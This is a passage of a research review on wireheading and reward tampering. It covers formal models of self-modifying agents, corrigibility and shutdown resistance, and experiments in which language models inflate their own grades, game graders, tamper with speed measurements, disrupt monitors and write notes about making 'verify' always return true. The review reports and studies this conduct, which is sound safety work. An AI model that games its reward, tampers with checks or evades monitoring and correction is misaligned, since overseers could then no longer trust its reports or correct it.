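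Tyler agreed with Welch about one kind of machine. If a system decides that its goal is its own pleasure, he wrote, "it will come to wirehead itself as it self-improves". Here self-improvement leads to wireheading, so the two are stages of one process rather than competing outcomes. Welch likewise assumed a machine clever enough to understand itself, but did not say how much cleverer it might become before it wireheaded. The writers who compared the two outcomes leaned toward self-improvement without wireheading. Hutter guessed in 2012 that AIXI would improve itself but not take drugs, and Yudkowsky predicted in 2002 that a reward-trained machine would delete its reward system and keep its goals.

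### Doubts about the growth itself

Someone could consider wireheading the more likely outcome without thinking it very likely, if they thought an intelligence explosion even less likely. Hanson was sceptical of runaway growth as early as 1996. Dan Clemmensen had told the Extropians that people and companies are bad at improving themselves, but that a superintelligence running on computers would be good at it because it could understand and reprogram itself. In *Darwinian Extropy*, Hanson (1996) asked why it should understand itself any better than people understand themselves, and added that understanding might not lead to much improvement anyway. Eurisko supports his doubt, since it could read all its own rules and still needed Lenat. But Hanson gave no reasons for the answer he expected. A program can also copy itself, alter one part and compare the two versions, which no person can do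 with a brain.

Later critics put the question in equations. On SL4 in February 2009, Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, asked members to state their assumptions as explicit models and offered one in which each unit of effort adds the same amount of capability. Effort in that model comes from outside, so capability never feeds back into its own growth. Bostrom later used a model that allows for feedback, in which

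rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When the system works on itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, so if recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that recalcitrance may rise too, because a system will find the easy improvements first. Suppose that intelligence starts at 100 and is initially growing by 10 a month. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles about every seven months and passes 100,000 within six years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system keeps gaining 10 a month and reaches only about 800 in the same time. If recalcitrance rises more slowly than intelligence, growth will be between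 these two cases. The outcome therefore depends on how fast recalcitrance rises, which Benthall does not measure.

Benthall instead examines prediction, an ability that almost any goal requires. A program can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only as far as its hardware allows. It cannot intelligently improve its prior, the beliefs it holds before it sees any data, because by definition nothing it has learned went into them. Better data would improve its predictions without limit, but the program has to get that data from outside.

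This amounts to an argument that agents sealed off as Mahoney wanted would soon run out of improvements. The weak point is the claim that this would happen soon, because Benthall shows that ceilings exist but not how far below them a program starts. A program with inefficient code may have much room to improve. An AI also does not have to be sealed off, since it might buy computers and run experiments. Benthall lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown and says that the argument is not decisive.

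Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the broadest case. It begins with how much growth an explosion requires. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
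- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time shrinks to nothing, the program is still only ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way, as they have for computer chips, whose smallest parts are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance lags behind computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

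The last reason is the weakest, because it depends on the choice of scale. In chess and Go, every 400-point gain in Elo rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad could fairly reply that nobody has shown which scale measures intelligence, but that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides.

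Thorstad is more convincing against Chalmers. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer.

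Thorstad's case rests heavily on the burden of proof. It shows that Chalmers and Bostrom have not established that AI would make decades' worth of progress in months and keep up that pace until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. The case does not rule out growth continuing until machines are far more capable than any person, and Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not greatly hinder going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people now know.

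## Mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves

In 2009, Welch and Tyler argued about whether clever machines would wirehead, but each had a different machine in mind. From 2011, several researchers avoided this confusion by specifying exactly what a machine maximizes and working out what it would do if it could change its inputs or its own code. Much of their work builds on AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner.

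### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives an agent a "delusion box", which represents any mechanism that lets the agent change its observations before receiving them. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program, *d*, for the box. When the world sends an observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). Initially, *d* leaves observations unchanged.

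They considered four types of agent, which differ mainly in what they count as success:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward, which arrives as part of its observation. It uses the box to set the reward to 1, the maximum.
- The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and a sooner success is worth more. It uses the box to produce those observations.
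- The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It uses the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent prefers observations that it thought improbable, because they rule out the most theories about its world. It does not keep using the box, because the output of a program it wrote itself reveals nothing about the world outside.

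An agent has to be fairly confident that the box exists before using it. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *p*, since a real box gives a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). This threshold is 67 percent for an agent that expects half the maximum reward from leaving the box alone, and 91 percent for one that expects nine-tenths of it.

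The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If faking success takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, confidence above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent, is enough. Ring and Orseau called these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they lacked rigorous proofs for some of them.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. However, some knowledge-seeking agents stop exploring when they find a source of random noise. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran three of them in a simulated maze that contained such a source. Two sought improbable observations, much as Ring and Orseau's agent does, and they stayed by the noise and stopped exploring. The third sought information about how the maze worked, and it explored normally. A knowledge-seeking agent is also hard to use for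 practical tasks, because it has no reason to do a task, such as translating a contract, once it has learned all it can from doing so.

Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent could in effect die. In one simplified case, the only possible replacement for the agent's code is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it can hold its reward at 1 for as long as that code runs. It can still watch for danger because it only has to fake its reward. The other two types of agent that use the box must also replace the rest of their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening around them.

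*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reaches a similar conclusion, without the simplified case, about a machine that takes over much of the economy before fixing its reward. But an agent whose only goal is to survive may also stop learning. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers such a world likely enough, it will never try that action again, even if the danger has passed.

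### Three ways to value a rewritten future

The delusion box changes what an agent sees, whereas *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change their own goals. It formalizes Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them.

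In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. (In a second version it chooses its next policy, the rule that picks its actions.) Their example is a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it sends the command depends on which of three formulas it uses to value its actions:

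| Agent | Value of an action at step *t* | What picks the later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[ Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) × *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ) ] | the present policy, π |
| Ignorant | E[ Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) × *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ) ] | the present policy, π |
| Realistic | E[ Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) × *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ) ] | the policy in force at each later step, πₖ |

Here *t* is the present step, and the sum Σ runs over every step *k* from *t* onwards. The history *h*ₖ lists everything the agent has done and observed up to step *k*, except its self-modifications. The utility function *u* assigns each history a number from 0 to 1, and its subscript gives the step at which the agent has that function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. E means the average over what the agent believes might happen.

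The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step with the function they have now. The ignorant agent predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes in itself, while the realistic agent predicts how each change would alter its later behavior.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, for the hedonistic agent, no policy beats switching to a utility function that always returns 1. This earns the highest total the formula allows, 1/(1 − γ), and requires only that such a function be available. They also proved that, for the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in one self-modification have equal value, so the agent has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so.

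The theorem about the realistic agent assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula. It also assumes "modification independence", meaning that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its first utility function depends on which modifications it has made. Under these assumptions, however often the agent has rewritten itself, every action it takes is as good by its first utility function as the action its first policy would have chosen. Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that all optimal policies make only harmless changes, which is more useful for safety because a designer cannot control which optimal policy an agent ends up with.

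Safety therefore requires the conditions Yudkowsky gave informally in 2001. The agent must foresee what a change would do and judge it by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues admit that the result is "nearly tautological", since they measure success by the agent's initial utility function and the realistic agent maximizes that same function. The proof is still useful because it makes the assumptions explicit, and later work has tested several of them.

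### An agent that counts primes

Tyler's prime-finding machine shows how the three formulas differ. Suppose the agent's utility function is a counting routine that checks each day's work for new primes and returns a score. A day of searching scores 0.5 and an idle day scores 0. While searching today, the agent can also overwrite the routine with one that returns 1 every day. Any behavior would then score 1, so suppose the agent would idle from tomorrow on. With γ at 0.9, a score of 1 every day gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

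| Agent | Value of keeping the counter | Value of overwriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | overwrite |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | keep |

The hedonistic agent gives the overwritten future the maximum score because it uses the new routine to score it. The ignorant agent uses the old routine but wrongly expects to keep searching for primes after the overwrite, so the overwrite doesn't change its score. The realistic agent also uses the old routine, but it foresees that it would find primes today and none afterwards. Its score of 0.5 is the only correct estimate of how many primes the overwrite would produce.

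The agents also respond differently to real improvements. Suppose a rewrite would raise the score for a day's search from 0.5 to 0.6, starting tomorrow. The realistic agent values the rewrite at 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9, more than the 5 it expects otherwise, so it makes the change. The ignorant agent expects to go on searching at its old speed and sees no benefit. The hedonistic agent still prefers the overwrite, which it values at 10. The same foresight that protects the realistic agent from wireheading thus lets it recognize self-improvement. But the theorem doesn't cover such cases, because an agent whose first policy is already optimal has nothing to improve. It shows that a perfect agent would keep its goals, but leaves open whether an imperfect agent would keep them while becoming perfect.

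### When the reward signal is the goal

In a variant of this example, the counter is a number in memory, and the agent's utility function returns that number. Searching still makes the counter show 0.5 a day, but the agent can jam it at 1. By its present utility function, the realistic agent now values searching at 5 and jamming at 10, so it jams the counter.

The theorem holds here but does not help, because the agent has not changed its utility function, which was always "a high number on the counter". It would even resist attempts to replace that function with one that counted real primes. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that their result does not prevent the chess agent from altering the chess program to report false wins. They reserve the word "wireheading" for this kind of tampering with incoming evidence. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025)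 points out that better wording of the reward will not help when an agent controls its own reward signal, so wireheading needs a different remedy from a badly written reward.

Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Ring and Orseau note that this requirement would not stop an agent from using the delusion box. If utility is the reward signal, faking the signal does raise utility.

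Aslanides built a demonstration of this that runs in a web browser. A simplified version of AIXI searches a maze for a dispenser of rewards, as its designer intended. One tile in the maze lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles reliably. The agent can plan only six steps ahead, so it keeps searching until the tile is within six steps, then heads straight there. After that, "every action is bliss", and the agent stops doing anything useful.

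Aslanides designed the maze to produce this result, so the experiment doesn't show how often a learning system would find such a tile by itself. But as with a machine rewarded for clean floors, the agent's behavior didn't reveal its goal until it could tamper.

### Using reward as evidence

One way out is to stop treating the reward as the goal. In Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about what people want. They split the reward into two parts. The inner reward is what a human judge gives to the true state of the world. The observed reward is what reaches the agent:

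observed reward = *d*ₛ(inner reward)

The delusion function *d*ₛ describes how the agent's sensors change the reward signal when the world is in state *s*. It leaves the reward unchanged if the sensors work, but may return 1 regardless of the judge's assessment if the agent has jammed them.

Like Dewey's value learner, such an agent might still manipulate the evidence it sees. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent believes with probability 2/3 that its judge dislikes it losing (−1) and with probability 1/3 that its judge likes it losing (+1). A neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1, it will observe a reward of 1 for losing, which fits only the theory that the judge likes it to lose. The agent therefore expects to become certain of that theory and score 1, rather than the 0 it would get from the neutral position.

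Everitt and Hutter's solution is a constraint on the agent's actions. For every state *s* that an action might lead to, and every possible reward *r*, the action must satisfy

B(*r* | *s*) = C(*r* | *s*)

B is the probability that the agent will observe *r* in that state. C is the probability that *r* is the correct reward for that state, given what the agent now believes about the judge. Losing with a jammed sensor fails the test because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 but sees only a one-third chance that this reward is correct. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent limited to permitted actions values each action by its current beliefs about what the judge wants. Losing is therefore worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, and the agent stays in the neutral position.

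The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare the agent to a person looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change the person's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Jamming the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

The method's main attraction is that designers do not have to list every way of tampering. In a small test, Everitt and Hutter let agents choose among 20 states, made by combining five situations with four delusion functions. These functions left the reward alone, reversed its sign, fixed it at −3, or fixed it at 3, the maximum. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the reward fixed at 3. The constrained agent worked out how likely each of ten candidate utility functions was from two states that its designers knew to be free of delusion. Under most settings,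 the constraint left it only delusion-free states to choose from.

The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. It also requires that B and C agree whenever the sensors work, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee this outside small examples. The constraint applies to every state with any chance of occurring, so it could forbid an agent to cross a room if it might bump its camera on the way. Yet it permits some pointless tampering, such as fixing the sensor at 0 in the neutral chess position, where the agent expected a 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter think that agents will rarely tamper without a reason, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

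### Causal diagrams of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* combines these problems in one framework and adds people who can correct the reward function. The framework uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out a reason for tampering, but it cannot prove that one exists.

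The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's inputs. The prime-counting agent tampers with its reward function when it replaces its counting routine, and with the inputs when it jams the number that the routine reads.

A small grid world shows the first problem. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but by mistake its reward function pays +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes a square marked "user", the user corrects the function. Two other squares are switches that flip the payments for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement learner sets both to +1 and collects everything. Four alternative designs behave as follows:

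| Design | What the agent does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| It judges the future by its present reward function and foresees how a change to that function would alter its behavior | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks | It resists the correction of mistakes |
| It judges the future by its present reward function and plans as if that function will never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and gathers diamonds | It does not protect its reward function from accidents |
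| It treats what the user does as evidence about the intended reward | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds | The designers must specify how the evidence relates to what the user wants, and a mistake can lead the agent to ignore valid corrections |
| It uses the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds | It needs a lot of computation, and can ignore a correction that the safe policy would not have led to |

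The agent that gathers rocks corresponds to the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' 2016 paper. It protects its goal perfectly, but the goal is wrong. The paper foresaw this problem and warned that a realistic agent might also remove its own ability to learn new values or to explore, if either lowered its expected utility. The second design in the table works much like the paper's ignorant agent, which doesn't account for changes to itself. In the paper this was a weakness because the agent might damage itself by accident, but here it lets people correct the agent. Designers have to decide whether accidental self-damage or a wrong goal that the agent protects is the greater risk.

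The two designs in which the agent learns what the user wants let it plan for future corrections. But they also give it a reason to seek information, which it might do by forcefully interrogating the user.

The results for all four designs depend on assumptions about the reward function. For instance, the function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the function, the agent might change it to persuade them it will cooperate. The function also must not reveal anything about how the world works, or an agent that foresees changes might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

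In a second grid world, the agent tampers with its inputs. It sees only four squares at a time, and it can stick fake diamonds onto its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard reinforcement learner fills its view with fakes and walks to the goal area. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history, including when it added the fakes. A suitable reward function always exists if some fixed way of behaving reliably achieves the task. But designers may need to know that behavior to write the function, in which case they could have programmed the behavior directly.

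In the other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, the reward depends on what the agent believes about the world, so an agent that remembers taping up pictures of diamonds gets no reward for them. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be hard when those beliefs are numbers inside a neural network. The agent also needs an accurate model of the world. Hibbard thought this was a small extra requirement, since an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as harming itself by accident.

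Designers can combine belief-based rewards with an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change. This combination removes both of the agent's reasons to tamper under the paper's assumptions, but it does not help designers write a good reward function.

### Agents that accept correction

An agent is usually called "corrigible" if it has no reason to block changes that people make through agreed channels. Hudson (2025) proved in *Corrigibility Transformation* that nearly any goal has a version that accepts correction and performs just as well until a correction arrives. The realistic agent's resistance to correction had once seemed unavoidable for an agent with stable goals.

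Hudson's example is an agent that must cross a square where it may receive a signal to shut down. It can go straight to its target or make a detour to press a button that disables the signal. Suppose that going straight is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 6 if it obeys, while the detour is worth 9 either way. Left alone, the agent goes straight and refuses. If its designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour. Hudson's method changes the scores in three steps:

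1. Let the agent refuse corrections at no cost, so that it has no reason to go out of its way to prevent them.
2. Score each route by what it would be worth if the agent refused. Going straight scores 10 and the detour scores 9, whether or not the agent actually refuses.
3. Add a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting corrections. Going straight and accepting now scores 10.1, the highest of the four options.

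The agent maximizes only its immediate score, so it has no future score to protect. Because it receives the score when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, it has no reason to rewrite its goal afterwards. Hudson also tried the idea on language models by changing only their prompts. This greatly reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

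The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent having that goal, and that disrupting corrections leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The method doesn't change the agent's other choices, so if the original goal was a high number on a counter, the modified agent would presumably still jam the counter, though it would let people correct it afterwards.

### Small errors that grow

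The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if an agent's choices can fall short of the best by a small amount, ε. They found that after *t* steps of possible self-modification, the value the agent has lost, compared with what it could still have achieved, can be as large as

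ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an error tolerance ε of 0.01, the most an agent can lose is 10. The possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 1.7 at step 50 and the full 10 by step 67. It grows because the agent discounts future losses. At the first step, losing everything from step 67 onwards counts as a loss of 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a rewrite that causes it. An agent that cannot modify itself does not face this risk, because it chooses again at every step.

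Other kinds of error, such as mistaken beliefs about the world, a wrong discount factor or a slightly wrong utility function, cause losses that stay within a fixed limit however long the agent runs. In the same example, an agent that optimizes perfectly but has a utility function off by at most 0.01 can lose no more than 0.2. An agent with these errors still makes the best choice by its own standards, so it never accepts a rewrite that looks worse by those standards.

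These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline like this. Their model also leaves out people who could correct the agent. But the result matters for recursive self-improvement because a machine with room to improve is by definition an imperfect optimizer. It may lose its original goals through a series of poor rewrites without tampering with its reward.

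### Why no automatic evaluator is perfect

A realistic agent must also work out what each rewrite would do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proved that no program can do this for every possible rewrite. The paper considered an evaluator that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version of a program. Ideally, the evaluator would accept every real improvement and nothing else.

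Suppose that a program succeeds if it outputs 1, and that the current version outputs 0. Someone can write a new version that runs the evaluator on itself, then outputs 0 if the evaluator accepts it and 1 if the evaluator rejects it. The evaluator will be wrong about this version, because it will either accept a change that improves nothing or reject a real improvement.

Adding randomness does not help if the evaluator must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every case. Hiding the evaluator's code makes the troublesome program harder to write, but that program still exists. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is close to Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. They also proved that the problem remains even if the evaluator only has to find one real improvement in a list of proposals.

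A designer can still build an evaluator that never approves a bad change, such as the proof check in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but any such evaluator will miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorem does not cover human judges, but it covers any computer program that fits Mahoney's rule that a parent must have sole authority to judge its children.

In practice, evaluators set time limits. If each test has a fixed time limit and there are finitely many proposals, an evaluator can run them all and pick one that scores better. But the program's true quality may fall while its score rises. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of programs. With ten tasks, for example, the first version can solve all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve another. After five rounds, the score has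 risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5.

Nothing in this series tampers with the evaluator, so it is reward hacking, not wireheading. It is also self-modification in which every accepted change looks like progress. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the decline could be if the program adapted to the retesting schedule.

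## Language models that grade their own work

In Moser and colleagues' proofs, the evaluator is separate from the program it judges. Developers of language models often let the two overlap. In a training method called Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes its own answers, and the criticism helps produce its training data. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Demitri Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Hans Ethan Ting of Ateneo de Manila University went further and trained models whose entire reward was the grade they gave themselves.

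### When tampering beats honest work

Africa and Ting begin with a short proof. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the proof needs three conditions:

- Tampering always brings the full reward of 1.
- Honest work brings at most *r* per step on average, where *r* is less than 1.
- The agent can tamper in every situation it might reach.

An agent that tampers at every step collects the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the discount factor. An agent that works honestly for one step, and then does as well as it possibly can, collects at most

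*r* + γ/(1 − γ)

The first total is larger by 1 − *r*. If honest work earns 0.2 a step, doing one step of it lowers the agent's total by at least 0.8, no matter how much the agent values the future.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. A trainer who notices tampering may stop it, which would give the agent a reason to work honestly, at least while being watched. The proof also concerns the best possible behavior, which a learning system may never find. Aslanides's maze agent ignored the tampering tile until the tile was within six steps. It was therefore still unclear whether ordinary training would lead a language model to tamper, and Africa and Ting ran an experiment to find out.

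### Two small models and three tasks

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have roughly 8 and 7 billion weights. The three tasks were classifying a film review as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. A standard measure called ROUGE scored each summary by how much of its wording matched a reference summary.

Each model was trained under three arrangements. In "Control", it only answered, and its reward was the external score. In "Honest", it also graded itself from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the external score. In "Selfgrade", the prompts were the same as in Honest, but the model's own grade was the reward. That is the only difference between the two, so any extra grade inflation in Selfgrade must come from using the grade as the reward.

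Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so each model saw every example about five times. A round of Selfgrade worked like this:

1. The model wrote an answer, then a grade.
2. The training program compared the grade with a running average of recent rewards.
3. If the grade was above the average, the program adjusted the model's weights to make both the answer and the grade more likely. If it was below, the program made both less likely.

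Suppose the running average is 0.6. The program reinforces a grade of 0.8 and discourages a grade of 0.4, even if the 0.8 went to a bad summary and the 0.4 to a good one. The average then rises, and soon a grade of 0.8 is no longer high enough to be reinforced.

On summarization, Llama behaved as the proof predicts. In Selfgrade, where it set its own reward, that reward climbed to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05. In Control, where it could not influence its reward, both were about 0.20.

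In Selfgrade, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75 percent of its sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat wireheading and doing the task as two sources of reward that add together. This is doubtful, because a correct sum in Selfgrade earned the same reward as a wrong one with the same grade. Mistral may have just kept a skill it already had.

### The overconfidence that remained

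Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average external score. On summarization, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so removing the grade's control over the reward reduced inflation by about 0.37, or two-fifths. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in Honest was close to zero or negative.

The remaining 0.55 is not surprising, because Honest did not reward accurate self-grading and so gave an initially overconfident model no incentive to change. ROUGE may also exaggerate the overconfidence, since it gives low scores to good summaries worded differently from the reference. A model could grade its work as a human reader would and still look overconfident.

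Inflation in Selfgrade was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20, than on summaries. The difference may mostly reflect how hard each task was. Once a model always gives itself a 1, its inflation is 1 minus its accuracy, so a model that is right 80 percent of the time can inflate its grades by only 0.2, while one that scores 0.05 can inflate them by 0.95. Africa and Ting think ambiguous tasks make tampering more attractive, because the model expects less from honest work, but task difficulty is a simpler explanation.

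### Replies to critics

Africa and Ting acknowledge that two small models and three tasks are a limited test. Larger models might resist inflating their grades, or might do it more subtly. In the comments on *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a forum post about the experiment, a reader asked whether Llama's arithmetic, which seemed to improve near the end of the 500 rounds, might have recovered by round 600. The reply was that the rise lay within wide error bands, though longer runs were worth trying, and that training would probably stop affecting the grade once the reward no longer carried any information. In the example above, when every grade is 1, no grade is above average, so the program has nothing to reinforce. This makes a late recovery unlikely.

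The same reader pointed out that a model grading its own summaries would learn to satisfy its own taste instead of people's, and the reply agreed. Everitt and Hutter's remedy for wireheading relies on some states that designers know to be free of delusion, and if the model's taste is itself the problem, there is no sound reward to recover. The reader also asked if two models could grade each other. The reply predicted that they would inflate each other's grades too, and called this indirect wireheading because each model's signal would pass through the other.

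A more basic objection is that the model in this experiment did not plan anything. The training program made high grades more likely because reward followed them, as it would have done with any other output. That is accurate, but wireheading as defined here depends on what an agent does to the measurement, not why, and H59 had no plan either. The objection does limit what the result supports. Bostrom and Welch predicted that a machine would understand where its reward came from and choose to seize it, and the experiment did not test that. Africa and Ting also made tampering as easy as possible by having the model write the measurement, so they showed only that trial and error finds a way to tamper when tampering is that easy.

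The forum post does not treat this as a pressing problem, because developers usually filter a model's self-evaluations before training on them. It would matter more if models learned continuously from their own judgments without supervision.

### What larger models expect their graders to reward

A model can earn high rewards without representing reward internally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In this study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, they faced the same difficulty as the trainers of the floor-cleaning machine, because a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves just like one whose goal is to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the task.

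The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents that said the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents that said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

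| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The late version already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so, and those describing an honest grader led it to stop.

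No model in this test changed a measurement or exploited a weak one. Each did what it expected a working grader to reward. The test is still relevant to wireheading because Welch's prediction was about machines that choose actions by expected reward, and o3 became more like such a machine during training. But Højmark and colleagues did not give the models a chance to take control of the grader, and their measure cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

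Training models to reward hack strengthened the tendency. The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, that other people had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

### Changing the score or finding the answer

Denison and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of language models editing the code that computed their own reward, which is wireheading in the narrow sense. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) lists their study among those showing that reinforcing some hacks in training can lead models to worse ones.

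Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training belongs to the same group. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), summarizes its results. Models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling models during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, though nobody fully understands why. The study mainly concerns the effects of reward hacking, so it does not show how often models tamper with a score. But a model that disrupts a monitor interferes with part of the system that judges it.

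Models have also tampered with tests that nobody had designed to provoke tampering. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster and instead interfered with how the program's speed was measured. This is a clear case of wireheading, whereas in many of METR's other examples the model exploited a flaw in the test without altering the test itself. Instructions did little to prevent reward hacking. According to the figures Rogero reproduces from METR, models hacked the reward 80 percent of the time with the original prompt, 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended.

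Rogero also reprints notes that OpenAI models wrote while working through problems in training. One reads, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." If the tests relied on verify, this would be the same trick as editing a test file to report a pass.

Most of the cases from 2026 are different, because the models were trying to get hold of the answers. Rogero collects several, including these three:

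| Model | Test | How often | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
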